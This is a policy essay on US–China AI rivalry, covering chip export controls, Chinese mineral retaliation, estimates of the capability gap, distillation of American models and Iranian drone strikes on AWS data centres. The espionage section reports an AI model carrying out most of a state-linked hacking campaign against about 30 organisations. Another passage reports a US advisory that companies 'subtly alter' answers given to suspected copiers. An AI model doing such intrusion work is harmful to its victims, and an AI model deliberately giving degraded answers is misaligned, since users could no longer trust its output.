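The United States has been making moves in AI for more than a decade, and we now have a record of what China did after each one. A Chinese action can follow an American one and still have other causes. Close timing and testimony from people who advised the Chinese government are both some evidence of a reaction. The best test is how China responds when the United States reverses a move, which has happened on a large scale only once.

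### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. That October the Obama White House published two papers on AI, one on its effects on society and one on research priorities. On 8 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. Under the plan, China was to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion).

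Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times in 2017 that AlphaGo's victory had made a deep impression on the country's politicians. The Taiwanese-born investor Kai-Fu Lee called the victory China's "Sputnik moment" in *AI Superpowers* (2018). American commentators noticed that parts of the Chinese plan resembled the Obama papers.

But AI was already on Beijing's agenda in July 2015, eight months before the match, when the State Council listed it among 11 priorities of its "Internet Plus" programme. AlphaGo probably brought forward and enlarged a plan that China would have written anyway.

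China's response to AlphaGo and the Obama administration's AI papers is weak evidence that a US push provokes rivals. The US government did not commission AlphaGo, and the papers discussed jobs and safety at length and did not declare a race. The response does resemble the Soviet reaction to Hiroshima, because in both cases leaders who had shown limited interest in a technology took it up in earnest after seeing it work.

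### The Third Offset and "intelligentized" warfare

The Pentagon's move came earlier and was openly competitive. In November 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced what became known as the Third Offset Strategy. The first two offsets used nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and precision weapons and stealth from the 1970s, to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces. The third would use robots, autonomous systems and AI to stay ahead of China and Russia.

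In October 2017 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the "intelligentization" of the armed forces, and a defence white paper of July 2019 described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. Intelligent warfare uses AI in everything from reconnaissance and planning to command and weapons.

*Battlefield Singularity* (2017) provides the best evidence of a link. Its author, Elsa Kania, is an American specialist on the Chinese military who drew on that military's own publications. Chinese strategists followed the Third Offset closely and feared that it would open a new technological gap between the two forces. AlphaGo also impressed them, because playing Go well takes something like strategic judgement. Their early ideas about AI drew heavily on American ones, but Kania expected this reliance to lessen as their own thinking developed.

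The rival explanation is that China's military was already moving toward AI. The one-sided Gulf War of 1991 shocked Chinese officers into planning for "informatized" war, fought with sensors and networks, and AI is the obvious next step. The Third Offset was partly a response to Chinese missiles that threatened American bases and aircraft carriers. Each side can therefore point to an earlier move by the other, which is typical of a security dilemma. Without the Third Offset, the Chinese military would probably still have adopted AI, perhaps a few years later and with less urgency.

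### The chip controls

Export controls on chips are the clearest case of an American push for AI dominance. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. On 7 October the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and many of the machines for making them. It tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024.

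China responded by funding its chip industry, replacing foreign technology and pressing companies to buy from Chinese suppliers. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Many in Washington had thought US export controls would prevent this. In May 2024 the state set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Companies that build chip plants in China must now show that at least half of their equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*. Naura, the largest of those suppliers, increased its revenue by 30 per cent in the first half of 2025.

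Some of the evidence that China reacted to American moves predates the 2022 rules. In April 2018 the Trump administration cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American components and nearly put it out of business. Within weeks Xi told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for". The remark set off a debate about which parts of the chip supply chain to bring home, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from China's main AI conference.

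Yet Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the American moves. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan. In May 2015 it launched Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that aimed to have Chinese firms supply 70 per cent of core components and materials by 2025. At the time, Chinese companies could buy almost any commercial chip they wanted.

The second of China's three chip funds, in 2019, had 204 billion yuan, 47 per cent more than the first. The same percentage increase would have given the third about 300 billion, but it got 344 billion, 15 per cent more than the trend. This comparison is crude. Three figures are too few to show whether American moves caused the extra growth, and the second fund came after the US had already acted against ZTE and Huawei, so the trend itself may reflect American pressure. But the earlier funds do show that the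 Chinese government cared about chips before October 2022.

The controls changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than the aims of their government. Nvidia, the American firm that dominates AI chips, once held 95 per cent of the Chinese market because its products were better. By November 2025 its share was close to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Chinese chip designers that had struggled to find customers now had a protected market. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) puts their share of shipments in 2025 at more than 41 per cent.

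A Chinese move that closely follows an American one may not be a response to it. In January 2025, two days after Trump announced the Stargate venture, the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan of finance over five years for the AI industry. The American announcement affected at most when the bank published its plan, because a bank can hardly prepare a five-year programme of that size in two days.

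### What happened when Washington relaxed

In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the best one it could previously sell there. American officials had come to worry that a complete ban was speeding up the growth of China's own chip industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. If China were pursuing self-sufficiency only in reaction to the controls, loosening them should have weakened that effort.

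Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s, according to The Business Times' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports*, but their government hesitated to allow the purchases. Officials called emergency meetings and considered making firms buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Aims to Begin H200 Chip Shipments to China by Mid-February* (2025). In January 2026, customs officers turned the chips away. Officials told companies to buy them only when "necessary" but did not define the word, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Later that month, Beijing approved more than 400,000 for three large internet companies.

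By late May Nvidia had still not delivered any H200 chips to China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August, and added that most of each company's allowance, up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the Chinese mainland. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The price of an eight-chip H200 server on the mainland had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan ($900,000). On 17 November, a day after new American export rules came out, Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

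Beijing was reluctant partly because of the terms of sale. Washington took 25 per cent of the price and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University describes Chinese fears that someone could tamper with the chips on the way or install a back door. It also argues that China is unlikely to build critical infrastructure on a supply that another country can interrupt.

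One explanation is that China is in deadlock, at least over chips, and would pursue self-sufficiency whatever America did. Made in China 2025 supports that reading. Another is that the controls changed Beijing's policy in a way that outlasted them. Before 2022 Beijing funded domestic alternatives but let its companies buy as many Nvidia chips as they liked. It began turning away good chips only after Washington had shown that it could cut off the supply. Both explanations are probably true. Beijing always wanted an independent chip industry, and the controls made it willing to give up much more to get one.

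### Minerals: China hinders back

Chips are a case of China racing. Its controls on minerals are a case of China hindering, and the timing is much more telling.

| American or allied move | Chinese control | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: the Netherlands, under American pressure, restricts chipmaking tools | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | 3 |
| 17 October 2023: tighter US chip rules | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite | 3 |
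| 2 December 2024: wider US chip rules | 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | 1 |
| 2 April 2025: Trump's global tariffs | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | 2 |
| 29 September 2025: US blacklists extend to subsidiaries | 9 October 2025: much wider rare-earth controls | 10 |

Chipmakers use gallium and germanium, and China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, according to Bloomberg's *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Rare earths go into the magnets in motors, missiles and hard drives. China refined 91 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

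The December 2024 ban is the strongest evidence in this record that an American move on AI chips provoked China to respond. China imposed it within a day, and only on the United States. Officials must have drafted it beforehand, but it was still a response. The actions in the last two rows are weaker evidence because China took them in response to tariffs and blacklists that covered far more than AI.

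In its October 2025 controls, China also borrowed the US practice of claiming authority over foreign products that contain or rely on domestic technology. It claimed authority over foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. It also said it would decide case by case on exports for the most advanced chips and for AI with military uses.

The mineral controls worked, and Bloomberg credits them with helping to make Washington back down. Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce at Busan in South Korea on 30 October 2025. *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (Hindustan Times, 2025) reported the terms. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended its extension of the blacklists for the same period. The United States also gave up a threatened 100 per cent tariff and halved another, while China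 promised to buy soybeans and drop its investigations of American chip companies.

The truce was still in force in early December 2026, but only through short extensions. In November the two governments extended most of it to 10 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that China had suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. Exporters still need ordinary licences, and China still prohibits sales to the American military. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has complained that China is not keeping the promises it made at Busan.

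That November, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in overseas data centres, which Chinese firms had been using to get around the controls. China's Commerce Ministry said that this broke the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, but about a week later it extended the suspension of its minerals ban by two months. Beijing may have judged the truce more valuable than prompt retaliation. The short extension also lets China keep threatening to resume the ban.

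The mineral controls hurt the United States regardless of China's lag in AI. They also hurt China, because every interruption gives other countries a reason to open mines and refineries, just as the American chip controls gave China a reason to build chip plants.

### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the American lead range from a few per cent to two years. The highest comes from Trump, who said in September 2026 that America was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him but cites no measurement to support the figure.

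The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). The tests DeepSeek chose for itself had put it level with models only two months old. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On its scale, DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times as high. CAISI's suite included tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. On one of them, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

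In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson published a smaller figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. They found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This figure compares open models with closed ones regardless of country, but people often quote it as the gap between China and America because most leading open models are Chinese and most leading closed ones are American. When Epoch AI compared the two countries, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

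In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI assessed only the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that required exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in about half. Still, it got further in the network attack than GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a month earlier, which averaged step 11. These results are preliminary and include no estimate of how many months Kimi K3 lags behind the American models.

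Other estimates express the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relays a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 per cent for June, down from 9 per cent in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent. Converting a percentage gap on a benchmark into months requires knowing how quickly scores are rising. The gap also shrinks automatically as the best models approach full marks.

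People who use the same scores can still disagree about how far Chinese models lag, because companies release models at intervals. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 110 in October. The lag is nine months if counted from the last American model it beat, and three if counted from the next one. A straight line between the American scores reaches 110 in April, which gives a lag of six months. scaling01 prefers this last method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*. The choice of tests matters as much. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half.

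The measures also show different trends. CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Rankings change within weeks. Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

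China's public models are probably four to eight months behind American ones in general ability, and further behind in skills that developers cannot easily prepare for. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead long enough for the United States to pause for six months and still be ahead. On these estimates, such a pause would use up most or all of the American lead.

### Did the controls protect the lead?

Supporters of the controls can point to China's lag in hardware. Chinese engineers told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese companies still train their most advanced models mainly on American chips abroad, and adapting models to Huawei's chips takes engineers' time. Congressional projections suggest that China will not make a chip equal to the H200 until 2028, about four years after Nvidia began selling it. Chinese contacts expect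 that developing a usable domestic version of the most advanced chipmaking machines will take roughly five years.

Critics accept most of this but argue that the controls created the competitor they were meant to prevent. Before the controls, China had many chip designers but no large customer willing to accept inferior products. Now customers, state funds and factories all support domestic chips. At the July 2026 conference, Huawei displayed a system that links 8,192 of its chips to work like a single computer. Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei hardware. China will not close its new factories if Washington revises its rules.

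The two sides are mostly describing different periods. China lags by about four years in chips but only by months in models, because Chinese developers rent computing power abroad, get more out of each chip and learn from American models through distillation. So the controls have slowed China where they apply but have had much less effect on its models. Alvin Wang Graylin concludes that the controls are "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly".

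Whether the export controls help America on balance depends on when AI becomes decisive. If that happens before about 2030, the controls will have held back Chinese computing power when it mattered most, which will outweigh a stronger Huawei in 2035. If it takes 15 years, America will have turned a customer that depended on its chips into a rival that makes its own. People who expect AGI soon tend to favour the controls for this reason, although they also have the most cause to worry about how China reacts. Nobody can observe what China would have done with unlimited Nvidia chips, but it might have built fewer of its own and also been ahead in models.

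Safety also suffers. Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that companies short of computing power use less of it for testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but Armstrong's model would predict the same behavior from a team that is behind and trying to catch up.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Judging by investment, China does not appear to be racing to build AGI, or at least not in the American way. American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's in 2025, according to Stanford University figures that Fudan University cites. The ratio was about 12 in 2024. The comparison leaves out much of what the Chinese state spends. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Martin Beraja and three other economists, estimated that Chinese government funds put about $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That money was spread over more than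 20 years and thousands of firms, few of which were trying to build AGI.

China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, ten times as much as the United States, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. That would be a great advantage in a long race, but most of the capacity serves factories, homes and electric cars, and China would have built it without AI.

Chinese government plans emphasise the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent uptake by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It set no target for AGI. The policy came a month after Trump's AI Action Plan, but the idea had appeared in the government's annual work report in March 2024. Local leaders, who carry out much of China's industrial policy, answer for jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability,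 as Graylin and colleagues report. These responsibilities give them little reason to take big risks in pursuit of superintelligence.

Chinese companies also give away many of their best models. This attracts users and developers abroad, but it is an odd way to seek a decisive advantage, since American competitors can download the models too. At most of the labs Graylin visited, AGI meant a system "smart enough to do human work" and was one of several long-term goals.

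The most revealing evidence is the 600,000 H200 chips that Beijing left in a warehouse in Hong Kong. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with a sixth as many similar chips, and it was then among the largest in the world. A government that thought AGI was close and would decide the balance of power would have brought the chips in at once and worried about Huawei's sales later.

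This evidence would not reveal a secret project, and there are other reasons to be careful with it. Chinese firms can use American chips in other countries, so keeping the chips out of the mainland does less damage than it seems to. DeepSeek, which is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model and is pursuing AGI. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its most advanced models, which would be a sign that it had begun to see them as strategic assets. Progress in commercial AI would also shorten any later crash programme.

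China appears to be mainly pursuing deployment and self-reliance, though a few of its companies are aiming for AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes its developers as racing "along other axes of progress". This supports the view that the United States is in a race that China has not entered. It also counts against the strongest version of the claim that a push backfires. Washington has restricted China's access to chips since 2022, and American politicians have talked openly of winning since at least 2025, but no Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI has visibly followed. So far the push has provoked a drive for independent chips and a willingness to cut off minerals. Both harm the United States, but much less than an all-out race would.

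### Russia

Russia is much less able to race. Sanctions since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 have restricted its supply of advanced chips, many of its programmers have left, and no Russian model is near the frontier. It has turned to China instead. At the end of 2024, Vladimir Putin ordered his government and Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads Russian AI work, to cooperate more with China. Graylin and colleagues list Russia among the reported founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries set up in Shanghai in July 2026. No major Western democracy was among them.

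Russia's reaction to an earlier American push may be a better guide. After the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, Russia did not try to match the American shield. In March 2018 Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-armed underwater drone and a hypersonic glider as his answer. Some of the work was older, and the glider grew out of Soviet research from the 1980s, when the threat was Reagan's Star Wars missile defence programme. If Moscow came to believe that American AI endangered its deterrent, it would probably respond in the same way, by building more nuclear weapons, including more unusual ones.

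## Espionage, copying and attacks on AI infrastructure

Spies and saboteurs want to keep their work secret, whereas China announces its controls on minerals because the threat works only if Washington knows about it. The public record of espionage and sabotage is therefore thin, and most of it comes from the victims or their governments. A jury's verdict, an official accusation and a company's report on its own break-ins also deserve different amounts of trust.

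### Spying and stolen secrets

The best-proven theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages of confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Under American law, economic espionage requires that the thief intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would do so. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Beijing had recruited Ding, so the verdict does not establish that it did.

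Ding began copying files in May 2022, five months before the US imposed its first broad controls on AI chips, so he was not reacting to them. An engineer who hopes to get rich in China has a motive to copy files even without a US push for AI dominance.

Some accusations of theft don't involve a foreign state. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken its secrets before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Google's security researchers say that hackers increasingly target AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, but some of them want ransom money or free computing power.

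In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's model Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

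Anthropic can see how people use its model, so its description of the activity is good evidence. Its attribution is harder to check because the company published little of the evidence behind it. China denied involvement. Even if Anthropic was right, this was ordinary espionage using an American AI. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the hackers wanted to slow down American AI.

### Copying by distillation

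Most of the copying that American officials complain about is distillation, which requires only a model's answers and no break-in. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of systematically distilling American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the six companies made millions of requests to American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

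Chinese developers train models on the output of American ones, and some have published papers about it. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and official documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the translations to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's researchers described a similar process in April 2025. Training one model on another's output, known as distillation, is not illegal in itself and is common elsewhere, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

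The allegations also concern secrecy, scale and official knowledge. According to CNN, Anthropic says that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of nearly 700 per account. Anthropic has the logs, but it also competes with these companies, which often charge less. The agencies say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 on a large amount of data from Claude. Moonshot has denied that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from distillation.

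The agencies' entry on DeepSeek gets some dates wrong. Its list of American models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January. The agencies may have confused the original models with later versions, and the mistake does not clear DeepSeek. But the entry gives no records that outsiders could use to check its other claims.

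China's embassy in Washington publicly called the accusation a "deliberate attack" on the progress of Chinese AI, and the foreign ministry said it was unfounded. At a private meeting with American officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators instead defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Khaleej Times. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific.

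The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. No public experiment has separated these causes. Doing so would require training the same Chinese model with and without answers from American models.

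Distillation is the form of hindrance described here that is most plausibly a reaction to American policy, though more to the chip controls than to any speech about winning. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team short of computing power can get one good answer from an expensive American model and reuse it many times. But a company with plenty of chips would also like to save money, and Chinese government documents encourage distillation mainly as a way to put small, cheap models into factories. China's developers would probably have copied American models anyway, and the controls gave them a reason to do more of it.

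### What copying does to a lead

Suppose again that a push gains America 12 months and China wins back eight, this time by copying. At a hypothetical cost of $10 billion a month, America has spent $120 billion for a four-month lead, or $30 billion for each month it keeps, and that spending has also paid for much of China's progress.

Whether a further push is worthwhile depends on how the copying works. If America spends another $60 billion to extend the original lead from 12 months to 18, three simple assumptions about copying give very different results.

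| What copying does | A 12-month lead becomes | An 18-month lead becomes | Gain from the extra push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers eight months, however long the lead | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Recovers two thirds of the lead | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Brings the follower to within four months | 4 | 4 | 0 |

All three fit the first example, so Washington could not work out whether to push harder just from knowing that copying recovered eight months. In the last row, the extra $60 billion buys no additional lead, and China's AI ends up six months more advanced than it would otherwise have been.

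Distillation probably falls between the last two rows. Once a company sells access to a new model, rivals can begin collecting its answers, and their delay depends more on how fast they can train than on how long the original model took to develop. But distillation does not copy a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, according to the Reuters review. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

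This dependence partly reassures supporters of a push, since a country that only copies can't overtake the leader. If the first state to build superintelligence wins everything, a four-month lead might be enough. But it is too short for the six-month safety pause that Aschenbrenner wanted a lead to make possible.

### Protecting the lead

A leader can make copying harder. A company can detect and block suspicious accounts, or keep its best model for internal use, though that means giving up sales. The government can limit a copier's access to the chips it needs for training. If these measures cut the time China recovers by copying from eight months to three, the American lead in the example is nine months.

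There are early signs that American safeguards against distillation work. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. An unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards, and said new limits on computing power could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

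Those limits come from the Commerce Department's rule on overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in American export rules. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, far fewer than a frontier developer uses.

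Safeguards against distillation and curbs on computing power affect different stages of AI development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the safeguards would mainly slow updates between flagship models, because developers use copied answers to refine a model they have already built. A shortage of computing power hurts more at the start, when developers train a new model from scratch.

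It is too early to say how well the protection will last. The reports of delay rest on unnamed sources, and some overseas data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. Three days before its delay was reported, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to its former head, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Nobody has proved the suspicion. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

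Better security can also increase the risk of an attack because, as Katzke and Futerman argued, a rival that can no longer keep up by copying has more reason to consider force. Security may therefore replace copying, a common and fairly mild response, with a rare and much worse one.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The only recorded military attacks on large commercial data centres had little to do with a race to AGI. In early 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated against Israel and Gulf states with American bases. On 1 March Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and another drone damaged a third, in Bahrain, by hitting close to it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres,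 called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

The strikes disrupted several large banks in the Emirates, payment firms and Careem, a ride and delivery service. Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that if one fails, the others can keep running. This works well against accidents. If each of three zones had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, two or more would fail together on about one day in 3,400. But an enemy can hit several at once, and in the Emirates two of the three zones went down.

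The damage lasted much longer than an ordinary outage. AWS's entire Bahrain region went offline in April after it lost a second zone. Most customers had already moved by 15 September, when Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026).

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. Amazon would not comment. An Air Force contractor said that sensitive military workloads stay in US facilities, though the strikes might have affected some contractors' data. The Guards' claim still had some basis. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, cites reports that American forces used Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify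 targets in Iran.

Later threats had similar motives. On 31 March the Guards named 18 technology companies as targets and accused American AI firms of helping to track people for assassination, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). Reports of another strike on Amazon in Bahrain followed the next day. In April the Guards threatened in a video to destroy OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

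In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles, this time in response to an alleged American attack on a nuclear plant under construction. *Iran Reports "Destruction" of AWS Data Center in Bahrain* found no independent confirmation. If the claim was true, the missiles hit part of a cloud region that had been out of service since April.

So if Iran was attacking AI at all, it was attacking a weapon already in use against it. It never said it wanted to stop an American company from building a more capable model. It was also already at war, so striking a data centre added little to its risks. China, by contrast, would have to start a war with a nuclear power to bomb an American AI project, and most of the sites would be in the United States, out of range of cheap drones.

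The strikes show that data centres can be hit in wartime, and that American companies have put some of theirs near enemies by expanding abroad. The Emirates is now reconsidering the design of a major AI data-centre project. The options include spreading it over several sites and putting parts underground, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. RAND's Rideout strategy recommends this kind of resilience.

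### No confirmed sabotage

Espionage and copying are common, but no state is publicly confirmed to have sabotaged or attacked a rival's frontier AI project to stop it. China's recorded behaviour towards American AI developers has not gone beyond spying, the lowest rung on MAIM's escalation ladder.

Successful sabotage might not become public for years. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, had been running for at least a year before outside researchers discovered it in 2010. An AI company might not recognise sabotage, or might prefer not to tell its investors.

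An American proposal comes closest to open interference with a rival's training. In their September alert, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised AI companies to "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected copiers, to make copying less useful. The measure is defensive, and a company is free to decide how its own model responds to people who break its rules. But it also means deliberately giving a Chinese developer worse training data, and an engineer in Beijing whose new model performs badly may find it hard to tell a defensive measure from an attack.

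## How each side reads the other: statements, summits and surveys

China will respond to what it thinks the American push is for, whether or not it is right. What China thinks is also the hardest part of the claim to test, because most of the public evidence is statements, and officials can have many reasons for making statements other than believing them.

A statement reveals little if the speaker would have made it anyway. To use invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China's leaders fear losing control of AI. If they would call for "human control" 90 per cent of the time when afraid and 70 per cent of the time when not, hearing the call should raise the analyst's estimate to only 56 per cent. A more awkward statement, which they would make 40 per cent of the time when afraid and 10 per cent when not, should raise it to 80. By the same reasoning,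 outsiders learn more from a warning to a ruling party's own officials than from a speech to foreign guests.

### What Beijing says about control and rivalry

In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He said that AI should always be under human control and that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Mint (2026), which carried a Wall Street Journal report, interpreted the second remark as a criticism of American chip controls, which are Washington's main tool for staying ahead.

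In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that Xi had mentioned "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI for the first known time. She said he may not have meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. Chinese officials have wanted "controllable" AI for years, and the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

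Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the same forum that Beijing treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and has given it more attention as they have approached the frontier. She left open whether the change is sincere. If it is, chip controls that hold China back could also delay the point at which its leaders take the danger seriously.

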